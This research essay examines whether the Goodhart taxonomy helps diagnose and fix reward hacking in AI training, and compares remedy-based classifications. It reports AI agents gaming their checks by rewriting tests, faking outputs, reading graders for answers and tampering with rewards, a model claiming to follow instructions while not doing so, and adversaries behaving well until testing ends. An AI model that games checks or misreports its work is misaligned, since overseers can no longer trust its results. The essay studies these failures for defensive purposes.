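Some researchers categorise Goodhart effects by the outcome of optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines both and adds a benign form.

| Outcome | What happens under extreme optimisation | An example |
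|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative among top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst answers |

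Papers differ in what they mean by "strong" and "weak." If heavy-tailed independent noise brings quality back to the average, El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the decline strong, while Majka and El-Mhamdi class the outcome as weak.

These categories are more informative than "regressional" about how selective a developer can be. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 14% if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, or about the top 48% if the correlation is 0.9. When both the goal and the error are normal, by their formula a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 should stay useful down to about the top one in 50 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the goal's distribution differs too, but it shows that a high correlation on ordinary answers isn't enough to justify hard optimisation.

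These rules can fail when error and quality are dependent. If they are independent, heavier-tailed errors are worse. But in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the worst answers get the largest errors, and lighter-tailed errors make quality fall faster. A random answer has an average quality of 1. Among answers scoring above 10, the average is roughly 0.01 with one error distribution and 0.001 with a lighter-tailed one.

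Harm is possible even without heavy tails. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives the quality predicted by each extra point of score at the top end:

quality gained per point = (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2 × Cov)

"Cov" is the covariance between quality and error, which is negative if the error tends to be larger for worse answers. They apply the formula where quality varies more than error, which makes the gain always positive. The gain can be negative when error varies more than quality. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 4, each extra point of score predicts 0.2 more points of quality when the two are independent, but 0.25 fewer when padding produces a covariance of −1.5.

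A developer can use the outcome categories to decide whether to keep optimising, but not how to repair the reward model. The categories also describe what happens in the limit of extreme optimisation, and developers usually stop well before that.

### What to measure before choosing

The developer of the reward model that favours long answers first needs to know how length affects quality on each kind of task, because the maths results show that one measurement can't cover all tasks. People could rate answers that vary in length but not in content, alongside answers that vary naturally. If extra length never helps, the developer can remove its influence. If it helps up to 200 words, a limit near that point would preserve the benefit.

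The developer also needs to measure the errors among the highest-scoring answers. A few hundred careful ratings, on the same scale as the reward, would show whether large errors fall mainly on poor answers. They would show less about the far tail, because the sample may contain none of the rare extreme cases. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for text that earned very high rewards. If the search finds huge errors that require little KL divergence, the developer should limit the reward and not rely on a KL penalty. If the errors are modest but concentrated in padded answers, one of the causal repairs makes more sense.

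Choosing among those repairs requires comparing them on the developer's own task, including cases where the longer answer really is better. The choice also depends on whether the developer can name the bias, which Wang and colleagues' penalty and the neuron method require but CausalRM and the RRM data don't. If the developer can't retrain the reward model, only the neuron method will work. The Goodhart category helps most in asking whether the developer will use the score to pick answers or to train the model that writes them, which can be answered without any measurement.

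## How well do the labels work as a shared vocabulary?

Even if labels don't settle which method to use, they might help people notice failures they would have missed or explain those failures to each other. They help with explaining only if people apply them in the same way. A few researchers report that the Goodhart labels helped them think, but people often disagree about which label fits.

### Noticing and explaining failures

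Ben Pace, a writer on LessWrong, gave the most detailed account of trying out the labels. He applied all four to an everyday proxy. If two people disagree, talk and end up agreeing, that is a sign that both reason and communicate well. Pace asked what would go wrong if somebody relied on agreement as the main sign of good reasoning.

For regressional Goodhart, he listed ways people can agree without reasoning well. They may have misunderstood each other, or they may share a background, like two economists who find each other remarkably easy to talk to. For extremal Goodhart, he considered cases where agreement, the proxy, is at its literal maximum, such as talking to an identical copy of yourself or becoming dictator of a small country. For adversarial Goodhart, he described yes-men, who pretend to agree because the boss rewards it.

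Causal Goodhart here means trying to reason better by agreeing more, and Pace found it the most useful category. He noticed that his long list of examples fell into three groups, each based on a mistaken belief. People may believe that a discussion that doesn't end in agreement was a bad one, that disagreeing with someone means they reason badly themselves, or that anyone who isn't trying to agree reasons badly. The first belief leads them to dismiss discussions that took longer only because the question was deeper.

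Pace wrote in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* that the exercise had clarified his thinking. He found extremal Goodhart the most surprising category but, on average, the least useful. After using the categories, he still wasn't sure what the remedy was, and he offered one general rule, to respect people by giving them time instead of deference.

*Embedded Agency* uses the labels to explain why it is difficult to give an AI system the goals its designer intends (value loading). Optimisation amplifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want, and the four categories separate the ways this can happen. Demski and Garrabrant add that the categories tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Adversarial failures come last partly because an adversary has a reason to behave well until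 testing is over, and partly because a system's own search may not produce adversaries until that search is powerful enough. They therefore warn designers that solving some of the categories does not mean Goodhart's law is beaten.

That warning would be harder to give if all four failures had the same name. The order is only rough, because causal failures depend more on whether somebody intervenes than on how hard they optimise. For example, someone who takes up basketball to grow taller will fail no matter how much or how little they practise.

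The labels can also help researchers connect their work, which is why Evan Hubinger welcomed the mapping by Krakovna and Kumar. He applied it to his own terms, outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designer wants. Inner alignment means that a trained model with goals of its own pursues that objective. Hubinger matched outer alignment to the gap between what designers want and what they state, and inner alignment to the gap between what they state and how the system behaves. Krakovna agreed about inner alignment, but she considered reward tampering, which also falls in the second gap, an outer alignment problem.

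The framework therefore helped them find where they disagreed, although they disagreed about Hubinger's terms rather than a Goodhart category. Krakovna also found that the concepts she struggled to match were usually the ones that confused her most. These reports all come from people who liked the framework enough to work with it, so they don't show whether learning the labels would help a newcomer spot more failures.

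### Different labels for the same failure

Pace had trouble classifying one of his own examples, which was that people tend to agree with you more when you have power over them, whether or not you reason well. He labelled it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal.

The example is hard to classify partly because it covers several situations. If subordinates fake agreement to win favour, the failure is adversarial. If a well-meaning manager notices that speaking forcefully brings agreement, and does so more often, the failure is causal, because the manager is intervening to raise the proxy. If somebody picks out the old conversations with the most agreement, power is one more source of noise, and the failure is regressional. Each of Pace's answers could be right for a different version of the example.

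Pace also suspected that many of his causal examples were really regressional, though he couldn't explain why. He thought regressional and extremal Goodhart were the same type of error in very different amounts, but he kept both labels because they lead to different warnings. For example, it is useful to warn people not to overrate those who think like them, but not to warn them against becoming a dictator by accident. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur together, as in the reward model with a break at 3, whose scores are noisy throughout. One reader thought the two were mutually exclusive, since a signal can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while.

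Specialists also disagree about how to classify one of the best-known problems in AI safety, in which an AI system takes control of the signal that rewards it. Krakovna and Kumar class this as causal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that it is adversarial, at least when the system finds it easier to deceive the person it works for than to do the job. *Embedded Agency* discusses a broader version, in which a system hacks whatever its designers have marked as the source of value, for example by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug. Garrabrant, who devised the categories, and Demski write that this could be extremal, because typical actions are nothing like it, or causal, because the system's intervention breaks the link between the feedback and the behaviour people want. They add that it could also be a fifth type, or something else entirely.

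The labels don't reliably distinguish overfitting from underfitting, two opposite errors in machine learning. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training data, and an underfitted one is too simple to capture the real pattern. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant classes many cases of overfitting as extremal. The 2018 paper puts underfitting in the same category, while Krakovna and Kumar describe regressional Goodhart as overfitting to the proxy. Someone told only that a learned proxy has an "extremal" problem can't tell whether to make the model simpler or more flexible.

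### Is regressional Goodhart really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "regressional Goodhart" isn't a case of Goodhart's law. Suppose height predicts basketball ability imperfectly, nothing else goes wrong, and a seven-footer is on average a better player than someone of 6 feet 3. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among very tall people. It has therefore not "ceased to be a good measure", and no regularity has collapsed. The critic would reserve "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error to be expected from an imperfect proxy, but concedes that people may underestimate this error when the proxy is highly correlated with the goal. "Regressional" could then refer to the part that surprises them.

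The founding texts partly support this criticism. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapses. Yet in their regressional model, cases with high proxy values still have better goal values on average than the rest. They also admit in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. Garrabrant had already written that adversarial Goodhart was the main mechanism behind the original law.

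But the criticism is overstated if the noise is heavy-tailed. In the cases that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values, so noise alone stops the proxy from being a good measure.

The critic also thinks "adversarial" is too broad and tentatively suggests some subdivisions. One distinction is between rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place and rewards that have the right maximum but create bad incentives along the way. In one example, an agent was learning to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the attempt without penalty. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards were hard to earn, so the agent learned to leave quickly and score zero. Another possible subdivision is corrupted information, which might include both an AI that falsifies its reward and executives who inflate earnings to collect bonuses,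 though the critic isn't sure those two belong together.

Manheim replied that much of his work since Garrabrant's post had accepted or addressed these points. He said the 2018 paper had made clear that adversarial Goodhart was less well understood than the other categories. In a later paper on systems with several agents, he had argued that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He agreed with the critic that many of these failures involve one party delegating to another, but said others are tragedies of the commons or cases where one agent directly corrupts another. He admitted that the later paper had been "less successful than I hoped at cutting through the confusion".

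He did not directly defend calling the regressional effect Goodhart's law. Instead, he pointed to the 2018 paper's link with the "tails come apart" effect, in which the highest scorers on one measure are usually not the highest on another. He also pointed to an unfinished series of posts that might clarify how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ.

### How the meanings have changed

The word "regressional" has since acquired a meaning nearly opposite to its original one. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each of 50 files individually. None of the six models followed the instructions in 60 sessions with the default prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would in all ten of its sessions, then processed the files in a batch. Shin argues that RLHF rewards what a model writes without measuring what it does,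 and calls this regressional Goodhart.

The Goodhart labels have also reached a wider audience. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) restates all four categories before discussing real-world failures, but its description of regressional Goodhart is so loose that it also fits the other three.

| Source | Meaning of "regressional" | Does a higher proxy still predict a better result? |
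|---|---|---|
| *Goodhart Taxonomy* | Selection also favours the difference between proxy and goal | Yes |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Selection also favours noise | Yes |
| *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* | The difference between proxy and goal "is important" | Unclear |
| Shin | The correlation "breaks at the optimum" | Not at the top |
| *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* | The correlation "degrades under optimization pressure" | Not under hard optimisation |

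A reader who takes the label from Shin and looks up Garrabrant's advice will find a recommendation to keep choosing the highest proxy score. Here, that would mean more training on a reward that doesn't depend on whether the model keeps its promise. Garrabrant also suggests finding a better proxy, which fits Shin's proposal that developers log what models do and measure it separately from what they write. By the original definitions, the failure looks more like causal Goodhart, because training can make a model promise more without making it do the work.

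Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who learned the word "regressional" from either of the 2026 papers would expect optimisation to backfire in a regressional case. They might then cap the score when they could have kept selecting harder and got better answers.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* gives the example of an agent told to "make it fast". With ordinary effort, fast code tends to be well engineered, but when the agent optimises hard for speed, it writes code that is fast and impossible to maintain. Garrabrant would probably call this extremal Goodhart.

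"Degrades" is also ambiguous, because a correlation can shrink while the proxy works as well as ever. In the worked example with noise only, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.71 across all answers but about 0.30 among the top 1%, because the top answers have similar scores. Each extra point of score still predicts half a point of quality. A developer who checked only the correlation among top answers could wrongly conclude that the reward model had stopped working.

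*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* changes the other labels too. It defines causal Goodhart as a case where proxy and goal share a common cause that optimisation doesn't move. This leaves out Garrabrant's own basketball example, in which the goal (height) contributes directly to the proxy (skill). Its adversarial category covers any optimiser that exploits the gap between proxy and goal, which could include almost all reward hacking. The paper also gives similar failures different labels. It calls the failure extremal when an agent writes trivial tests to maximise test coverage, and causal when tests pass without the careful development that usually accompanies passing tests.

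The meaning of "causal" had already changed between the two founding texts. In Garrabrant's post, the proxy correlates with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal because the correlation isn't causal in the right way. In the 2018 paper, the designer's own action changes the relationship, as when too many windmills slow the wind. This can happen even if the designer understands the system perfectly. Fixing the first kind of failure requires a better causal model, while fixing the second may only require the designer to do less.

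Majka and El-Mhamdi credit the 2018 paper with separating the cases but not with fully formalising the problem. The labels' meanings may have changed partly because later writers can restate a verbal definition without checking it against a model. But the regressional category came with a simple equation, and its meaning still changed.

### Sorting real examples

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* ends with a project that would test the labels. Somebody could sort a public list of specification-gaming examples into the four categories. In these examples, AI systems satisfied a stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. The paper also suggests using Wikipedia's examples of perverse incentives. Examples that fit badly might point to better categories.

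One web search found no completed sorting of this kind. No separate search was done for studies of how often raters agree, so such a study may exist.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* contains a small step in this direction. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents attempting command-line tasks, many of them by cheating. The collection divides the cheating into 11 types. The paper states that these map onto the Goodhart categories, but it assigns only four:

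- hollow implementations, which pass the checks without doing the work, are extremal
- faked outputs are also extremal
- reading the checking program to extract the expected answers is adversarial
- exploiting a loophole in the instructions is causal

None of the four is regressional. The paper doesn't report that anyone else checked the assignments, and different choices would have been reasonable. For example, faking an output could be labeled causal Goodhart, which Krakovna and Kumar describe as raising the score without doing the task. The detector learns from three yes-or-no facts about each record, such as whether the agent earned a reward, and doesn't use the categories, so the paper's use of them is interpretive.

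The team proposes labelling each hacked record with its Goodhart category and with the flaw in the checking program that made the hack possible. With thousands of records, they would probably need a language model's help, and their earlier experiment with one gives reason for caution. They grouped the records automatically and asked a language model to name the groups, hoping to get a taxonomy. After three rounds they had four names, but the groups had almost no relation to whether the agent had cheated, scoring 0.054 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The team concluded that the names reflected the wording of the prompt more than the data.

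Anyone who measures agreement between raters also has to decide whether an example can have more than one label. Adversaries work through the other mechanisms, so two raters could agree completely about what happened, yet one could label it "adversarial" and the other "causal".

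## Would a taxonomy organised around remedies serve research better?

Garrabrant sorted failures by mechanism and then attached remedies to them. A taxonomy could also start from the remedies and group two failures when the same action fixes both. Anyone who found the right group would then know what to do, whereas people who agree on a Goodhart label can still disagree about how to fix the failure. No study seems to have compared the two approaches in alignment, but several researchers have partly sorted failures by remedy. Software engineers and psychiatrists faced a similar choice decades ago.

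### A guide to designing metrics

Manheim, who co-wrote the taxonomy, has moved in this direction. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) cites the 2018 paper but sets aside its mathematics and names four practical causes of failure. Designers measure what is easy to measure, rely on a metric that correlates only imperfectly with the goal, misuse a correlation, or are confused about the goal itself. Misusing a correlation means either extending it to extreme cases or rewarding people for something that doesn't cause the goal, so this cause covers both the extremal and causal categories of the original taxonomy. Confusion about the goal has no category there, because the taxonomy assumes a coherent goal.

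Most of the guide is about remedies. Secrecy works because people can't game a metric they don't know, which is why schools keep exam questions secret. It tends to become less effective as people work out what is rewarded, so Manheim thinks a secret metric is most useful if the designer uses it once and then changes it. Randomisation, such as drawing the weights of several measures by lot, reduces the average benefit of any single trick. But random weights reflect the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may find them unfair.

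Diversification means measuring more parts of the goal. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, then science, art and sport count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them would reduce the pressure to drop them. But extra measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way, for example by cheating on every test.

Post hoc specification means choosing the metric after people have acted, so that the evaluator can ignore or punish any gaming. Late feedback motivates people less, and the evaluator's discretion can lead to corruption. Manheim suggests announcing a set of measures in advance and deciding afterwards only which ones to drop or how to weight them.

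Designers can also set a target instead of rewarding every extra point. A bonus for reaching a sales target gives staff less reason to alienate customers than a reward for every sale does. But a limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to keep their crews as close to the cap as possible.

The guide is most useful for choosing between remedies for the same failure. Secrecy, randomisation and post hoc specification all make manipulation harder, so knowing that people are manipulating a metric doesn't settle which to use. Manheim compares them by cost, speed, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption. A public authority has a heavier duty to be fair than a private firm, and might reject a secret metric that the firm could accept. The Goodhart categories don't help with that decision. However, his comparison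 table shows each remedy's drawbacks but not which failure it treats, so a designer has to work that out from the text.

He wrote mainly about managing people, although he says that poorly designed metrics in machine learning will be exploited too. Some of the trade-offs change in RL, because a model receives a very large number of scores during training and can learn from them to exploit a metric that nobody has described to it. Keeping a metric secret therefore works better for a final evaluation than for a training reward.

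Randomisation also loses much of its value as a separate remedy. Suppose a developer picks one of two reward models at random to score each answer. A trick that earns 10 points from one model and none from the other will earn 5 on average, the same as if the developer averaged the two scores. Training that maximises expected reward should therefore produce similar results under the two designs, apart from the extra noise. A remedy that is distinct for people may not be distinct for AI systems.

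### Three groups of remedies for reward hacking

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues is closer to what an alignment researcher would need. They attribute reward hacking to three forces and sort remedies by the force each one acts on.

| Force | Aim of the remedies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: the score leaves out much of the goal | Make the score richer or less misleading | Separate scores for separate qualities, rewards for individual steps, corrections for length, written rubrics |
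| Amplification: strong optimisation exploits small errors in the score | Limit how far and where the model can move | KL limits, rewards that level off, early stopping, restraints on best-of-n sampling |
| Co-adaptation: the model and its evaluator change in response to each other | Keep the evaluator up to date | Retraining on fresh answers, AI judges that score new answers during training, training the reward model against the language model's exploits |

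Compression lets very different behaviours, such as a sound calculation and a lucky guess, earn the same score. Process reward models address this by scoring each step of the reasoning. Other methods in this group have the reward model write a critique before it gives a score, which makes the basis of its judgement visible. A reward model can still give the right score for bad reasons, so some researchers also train it on the quality of its explanation.

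The remedies for amplification limit the damage from an imperfect reward without correcting it. One restarts RL from situations that appear in the human preference data, where the reward model has seen similar answers. Another estimates the reward model's uncertainty and flags answers on which it is unreliable. Wang and colleagues recommend combining less optimisation with reward reshaping, because reducing optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward can still be optimised too far.

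Co-adaptation between a model and its evaluator is both a cause of failure and the basis for a remedy. Updating the evaluator helps it judge the model's current answers, but if the two learn only from each other, they may settle on the same shortcuts. The survey therefore recommends anchoring them with human preference data, or training them against each other so that the reward model has to learn from the exploits it missed.

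The groups are named after causes, but methods are sorted into them by what they change. If a model pads its answers, its developer could adjust the reward to correct for length, stop training earlier or collect fresh comparisons, and each group contains one of these methods. The scheme lays out the options well but doesn't show which one to use.

Wang and colleagues sort the failures separately, by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, the difference between a correct answer and sound reasoning, the blind spots of its evaluator, or the environment, for example by rewriting tests. Their three groups of remedies have no clear place for fixing the environment. They recommend tamper-resistant test environments only as a direction for future research. The groups also omit inoculation prompting. A scheme built around remedies can therefore still leave out some of the more practical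 ones.

### Sorting by the designer's mistake

A third scheme comes from the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by what the designer misunderstood. It starts from a diagram in which an intervention affects a target and the target affects a measurement. The designer can be wrong about the structure (which variables affect which), right about the structure but wrong about the function (how much one variable changes another), or wrong about the randomness (how chance events are distributed).

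His examples come mostly from outside AI. Drug developers may have made a structural mistake if the protein plaques they targeted in Alzheimer's disease are only a symptom. Doctors who advised parents to keep small children away from allergens got the function wrong, because early exposure helps the immune system learn. Planners who underestimate how often severe accidents happen make a mistake about randomness.

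Mateusz crosses these three mistakes with three reasons for making them, which gives nine types. In a learning failure, the designer's understanding was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right at first, but the world has since changed. In a non-interference failure, it was right until the designer's own action made it wrong.

He says the reasons might help people find remedies, but he doesn't list any. Possible remedies include an experiment, which could correct a learning failure, a fresh check just before acting, which could catch a transfer failure, and a smaller intervention, which might avoid interference. The scheme would then separate the two meanings of "causal" Goodhart, since mistaking a correlation for a cause is a learning failure and slowing the wind with too many windmills is a non-interference failure.

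It also explains why the adversarial category overlaps with the others. Mateusz treats causal Goodhart as a mistake about structure and extremal Goodhart as a mistake about function, but treats adversarial Goodhart as a change in the environment between learning and acting. An adversary could change either the structure or the function.

The aspects are less useful than the reasons for choosing a method. A designer's mistake about randomness, for example, doesn't change the best intervention if the noise is simply added to the target, but can change it completely if the noise interacts with the intervention. The post also leaves reward hacking for future work, so we can only guess whether the scheme would help an AI developer.

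### Five failures, sorted two ways

The table below takes five failures from earlier experiments and pairs each with one remedy.

| Failure | Goodhart category | Remedy | What the remedy changes | Group in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model favours padded answers | Causal | Stop length from affecting the score | Reward model | Compression |
| A reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers as training goes on | Extremal | Retrain it on old and new comparisons | Reward model | Co-adaptation |
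| Simulated cars block on-ramps to raise average speed | Extremal | Penalise situations that were rare before training | Amount of optimisation | Amplification |
| A coding model rewrites its tests | Causal | Keep the tests in files it can't edit | Environment | None |
| Training examples contain hacks | Varies | Request the hack during training | Instructions | None |

The Goodhart labels group padded answers with rewritten tests. Both raise the score without improving the work, so a developer who has seen one has reason to look for other ways the model could do the same. But the labels don't show that the two need different remedies. A file permission can stop the model from rewriting tests, while stopping it from padding answers requires changes to the reward model.

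Sorting by what the remedy changes groups padded answers with misjudged unfamiliar ones, because both come from faults in the reward model. That would help a company decide who should deal with them. But it hides that retraining on fresh comparisons could fix the judgement of unfamiliar answers and still leave the padding, because human raters may prefer long answers too.

Sorting by remedy can also separate failures with the same cause. Suppose a developer locks the test files to stop a coding model from editing them, and the model starts writing programs that just return the expected outputs. Wang and colleagues list this among the common hacks of coding agents. Locking the files won't stop it, but hidden tests might. The two hacks therefore belong in different remedy groups, yet both happen because passing the tests is only a proxy for writing working code. A developer who kept this shared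 cause in mind would have expected other hacks after locking the files.

A single failure can also have several remedies. Four remedies reduced the test tampering that Khalifa and colleagues studied, so a taxonomy organised around remedies would have to list it four times or choose a preferred remedy.

### What a developer would gain and lose

The best argument for sorting by remedy is that developers can use it without first diagnosing the failure. Someone who can't tell whether a failure is extremal or causal can still ask whether to change the reward, the amount of optimisation, the environment, the training examples or the instructions. Going through these options might reveal a simple fix, such as locking a file, that they would miss in a long discussion of mechanisms.

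New methods are also easier to place in a taxonomy organised around remedies. Inoculation prompting works by changing the instructions, so it could have had its own heading as soon as it was invented. Other researchers could then have looked for more methods that change the instructions.

However, a list of remedies is limited by the methods known when someone draws it up, and methods change faster than the mechanisms of failure. Causal Goodhart was already a category when coding models began to rewrite their tests, but a list of the remedies available to AI developers in 2017 would probably not have covered that failure.

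Failures without a known remedy are even harder to classify by remedy. Garrabrant had no good answer to adversarial Goodhart from a superintelligence, but he could still name the problem and place it in his taxonomy. In a taxonomy of remedies, it would have to go under a plan he didn't believe in or in a group for all unsolved problems. The problems in that group would have nothing else in common, and they may be the ones that most need research.

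Wang and colleagues raise a related worry about tests for reward hacking. Developers who collect known hacks into a fixed test set may get better at catching those hacks but still miss new ones. Wang and colleagues propose training "hacker models" to look for exploits that nobody has listed. A fixed list of remedies carries a similar risk, because developers may come to see only the problems they know how to fix.

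Researchers also risk inferring a problem's cause from the remedy that fixes it. Selecting less strictly can help both when a reward model has heavy-tailed errors and when the high-scoring answers are of a different, worse kind. If it works, the developer still doesn't know which problem they had, and so doesn't know whether more ratings would allow stricter selection later. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) gives the psychiatric name for this error, "ex juvantibus" reasoning.

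A two-way table, with failures in the rows and remedies in the columns, could avoid the choice between organising by failure and organising by remedy. A failure with no known remedy would appear as a blank row, and researchers could add a new method as a column without changing the rest of the table. Wang and colleagues do something similar for image-based models and AI agents, setting out the kinds of hacking, their causes and the available remedies side by side.

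A two-way table would be more work than it sounds. Five failures and five remedies make 25 cells, and the pairs listed above fill only five. Khalifa and colleagues filled a sixth when they tried giving a model temporary permission to cheat on a test-tampering problem. A blank cell could mean that a remedy failed or that nobody tried it, so the table would need to record failed attempts, which researchers publish less often. Someone would still have to define the rows. If they used the four Goodhart categories, people would disagree about where to enter their results, as they already disagree about the labels.

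### Sorting software defects by their fix

In the early 1990s, IBM tried classifying software defects by remedy. Under the scheme described in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), the programmer who corrects a defect records what kind of correction it took. A defect that needed a formal design change is a function defect. One that took only a few lines of code to fix, such as setting a variable to the right starting value, is an assignment defect. Each of the eight types points to one or a few stages of development. A function defect points to high-level design, even if a tester only finds it at the end.

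The programmer chooses a defect's type when fixing it, so the type doesn't guide the fix. Managers use the types to decide which stage of development to improve, by comparing the mix of types at each stage with the mix they would expect. Function defects, for example, should be rare by the final system test. If there were many during the design inspection, few in the test of individual functions and many again in the system test, the test of individual functions probably missed them and should be improved.

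Chillarege and colleagues classified software defects by how they were fixed, because a programmer who has just made a fix knows what it was. They decided against asking programmers where in the process each defect arose, since the answers would be opinions. The same argument applies to reward hacking. The developer who stopped a hack knows whether they changed the reward model or a file permission, but whether the hack was extremal or causal is a matter of interpretation.

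In one pilot, they applied the scheme to a software component. In the last of four periods, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects made up nearly half of the total. They concluded that the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing more intensively. This is a sensible reading of the data, but they reached this conclusion after the fact, on a component chosen because its development had gone badly. Nobody had to act on the diagnosis, and no second team tested more intensively for comparison.

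They also recorded triggers, the conditions that bring a defect to light. For a serious class of memory errors in the MVS operating system, the most common triggers were boundary conditions, such as values at the edge of their permitted range. Timing triggered only 12.4% of these errors, though many people at IBM had believed it was the main trigger. The data suggested that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of them, for the same money or less, than testing on many hardware configurations, which had seemed the obvious method.

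Another team acted on such data while its project was still under way. Its product would interact heavily with other products, but the design review had found no interface defects by checking compatibility with them. That could mean an excellent design or a poor review. The team looked at the reviewers' backgrounds, found that they lacked experience with the other products, and held a second review. This comes close to selective use, because the team classified the defects first and chose its next step on that basis. But the paper doesn't report how many defects the second review found.

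The decision also depended on more than the fix. The team noticed a gap in one combination of defect type and trigger, which a list of fixes alone would not have shown. This supports the two-way table more than sorting by remedy.

The scheme began with five types, and IBM's team refined them into eight as it moved from a first trial to large products whose parts ran at the same time. The "function" and "assignment" types stayed the same. A taxonomy of fixes does become outdated, but at least in this case much of it remained usable.

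Later evidence comes largely from the scheme's inventor. In *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, Chillarege and Prasad (2002) again worked in hindsight, using triggers to look for the probable cause of delays in testing one product. In *ODC Properties*, Chillarege (2010) argues that the scheme does more than describe defects and has capabilities that a mere taxonomy could not offer directly. This is a claim of prescriptive as well as descriptive value, but the page lists the capabilities without data on whether they improve software.

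An AI developer could copy the method with little effort, since IBM's programmers needed at most about four minutes to classify a defect. Each time a team stopped a reward hack, it could record whether it had changed the reward, the environment, the training examples or something else. If most late fixes were changes to the environment, the team would have a reason to check environments more carefully before training.

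The comparison has limits. A software fix usually either works or doesn't, and a programmer can see which lines changed, whereas fixes for reward hacking are often partial and developers may apply several at once. IBM also knew roughly which defects to expect at each stage of its development process, and AI developers have no comparable record for hacks. A hack that nobody notices will never get a fix to classify, which matters more when the model has an incentive to hide it.

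### Validity and usefulness in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether their diagnoses should follow causes or help with treatment. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, proposed treating these as separate questions. They call a diagnosis valid if a natural boundary separates it from neighbouring diagnoses, with few patients in between, or if it rests on a clear biological difference, as Down's syndrome does. They call it useful if it provides substantial information about a patient's prospects or likely response to treatment, or leads to testable ideas about biological or social factors.

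By their standard, a diagnosis is either valid or not, but its utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using it. They found little evidence that most psychiatric diagnoses are valid but thought many were extremely useful. Schizophrenia, for example, may be an invaluable concept for psychiatrists but of little use to geneticists. Even psychiatrists may need two definitions. A narrow one predicts the course of the illness well, partly because it requires the illness to have lasted some time, while a much broader one works better for studying heredity.

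The Goodhart categories probably lack natural boundaries too, since they often occur together and specialists disagree about common cases. On Kendell and Jablensky's view, they could still be useful, but we would have to ask to whom and for what. Theorists and engineers needn't use the same taxonomy. A theorist trying to prove when optimisation backfires needs to distinguish between mechanisms, but an engineer with a failing model may get more from a list of things to change.

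They also warn that people start to treat a diagnosis as a real entity that explains a patient's symptoms, when it may only be a name for them. The same can happen with "extremal Goodhart". Saying that a model failed because of extremal Goodhart adds little to the observation that the proxy stopped working at high values, unless the label leads to a further prediction.

Their paper reviews concepts and earlier research, and doesn't measure whether diagnoses improve treatment. Vrigkou, Stamatakis and Umla-Runge (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the main purpose of diagnostic classification*, combined eight articles covering 9,276 mental health professionals. They estimated that 44% see the main purpose of diagnostic systems as communication between clinicians, and only 20% as informing treatment decisions. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval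 from 4% to 35%.

In a separate set of three articles, with 2,363 participants, clinicians rated these systems near the bottom for helping with decisions about managing patients, although experts generally say the systems are meant to guide clinical practice. A taxonomy can evidently become a profession's standard vocabulary without helping people much in choosing what to do. Researchers use the Goodhart labels in a similar way, except that clinicians at least seem to value theirs for communication. However, the surveys record opinions and contain no data on patients, whereas *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* suggests judging a classification by how people use it, how it affects their decisions and what happens to patients.

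Psychiatry has also dropped categories that didn't help. *Clusters, lines and webs* reports that the World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, abandoned the subtypes of schizophrenia because there was too little evidence that they predicted outcomes or guided treatment. Clinicians now rate six groups of symptoms on a four-point scale. Developers could perhaps rate Goodhart failures in a similar way, by scoring how noisy a proxy is, how poorly it tracks the goal at high values and how easily a model can raise it without doing the task. Raters might still disagree, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a failure was regressional or extremal.

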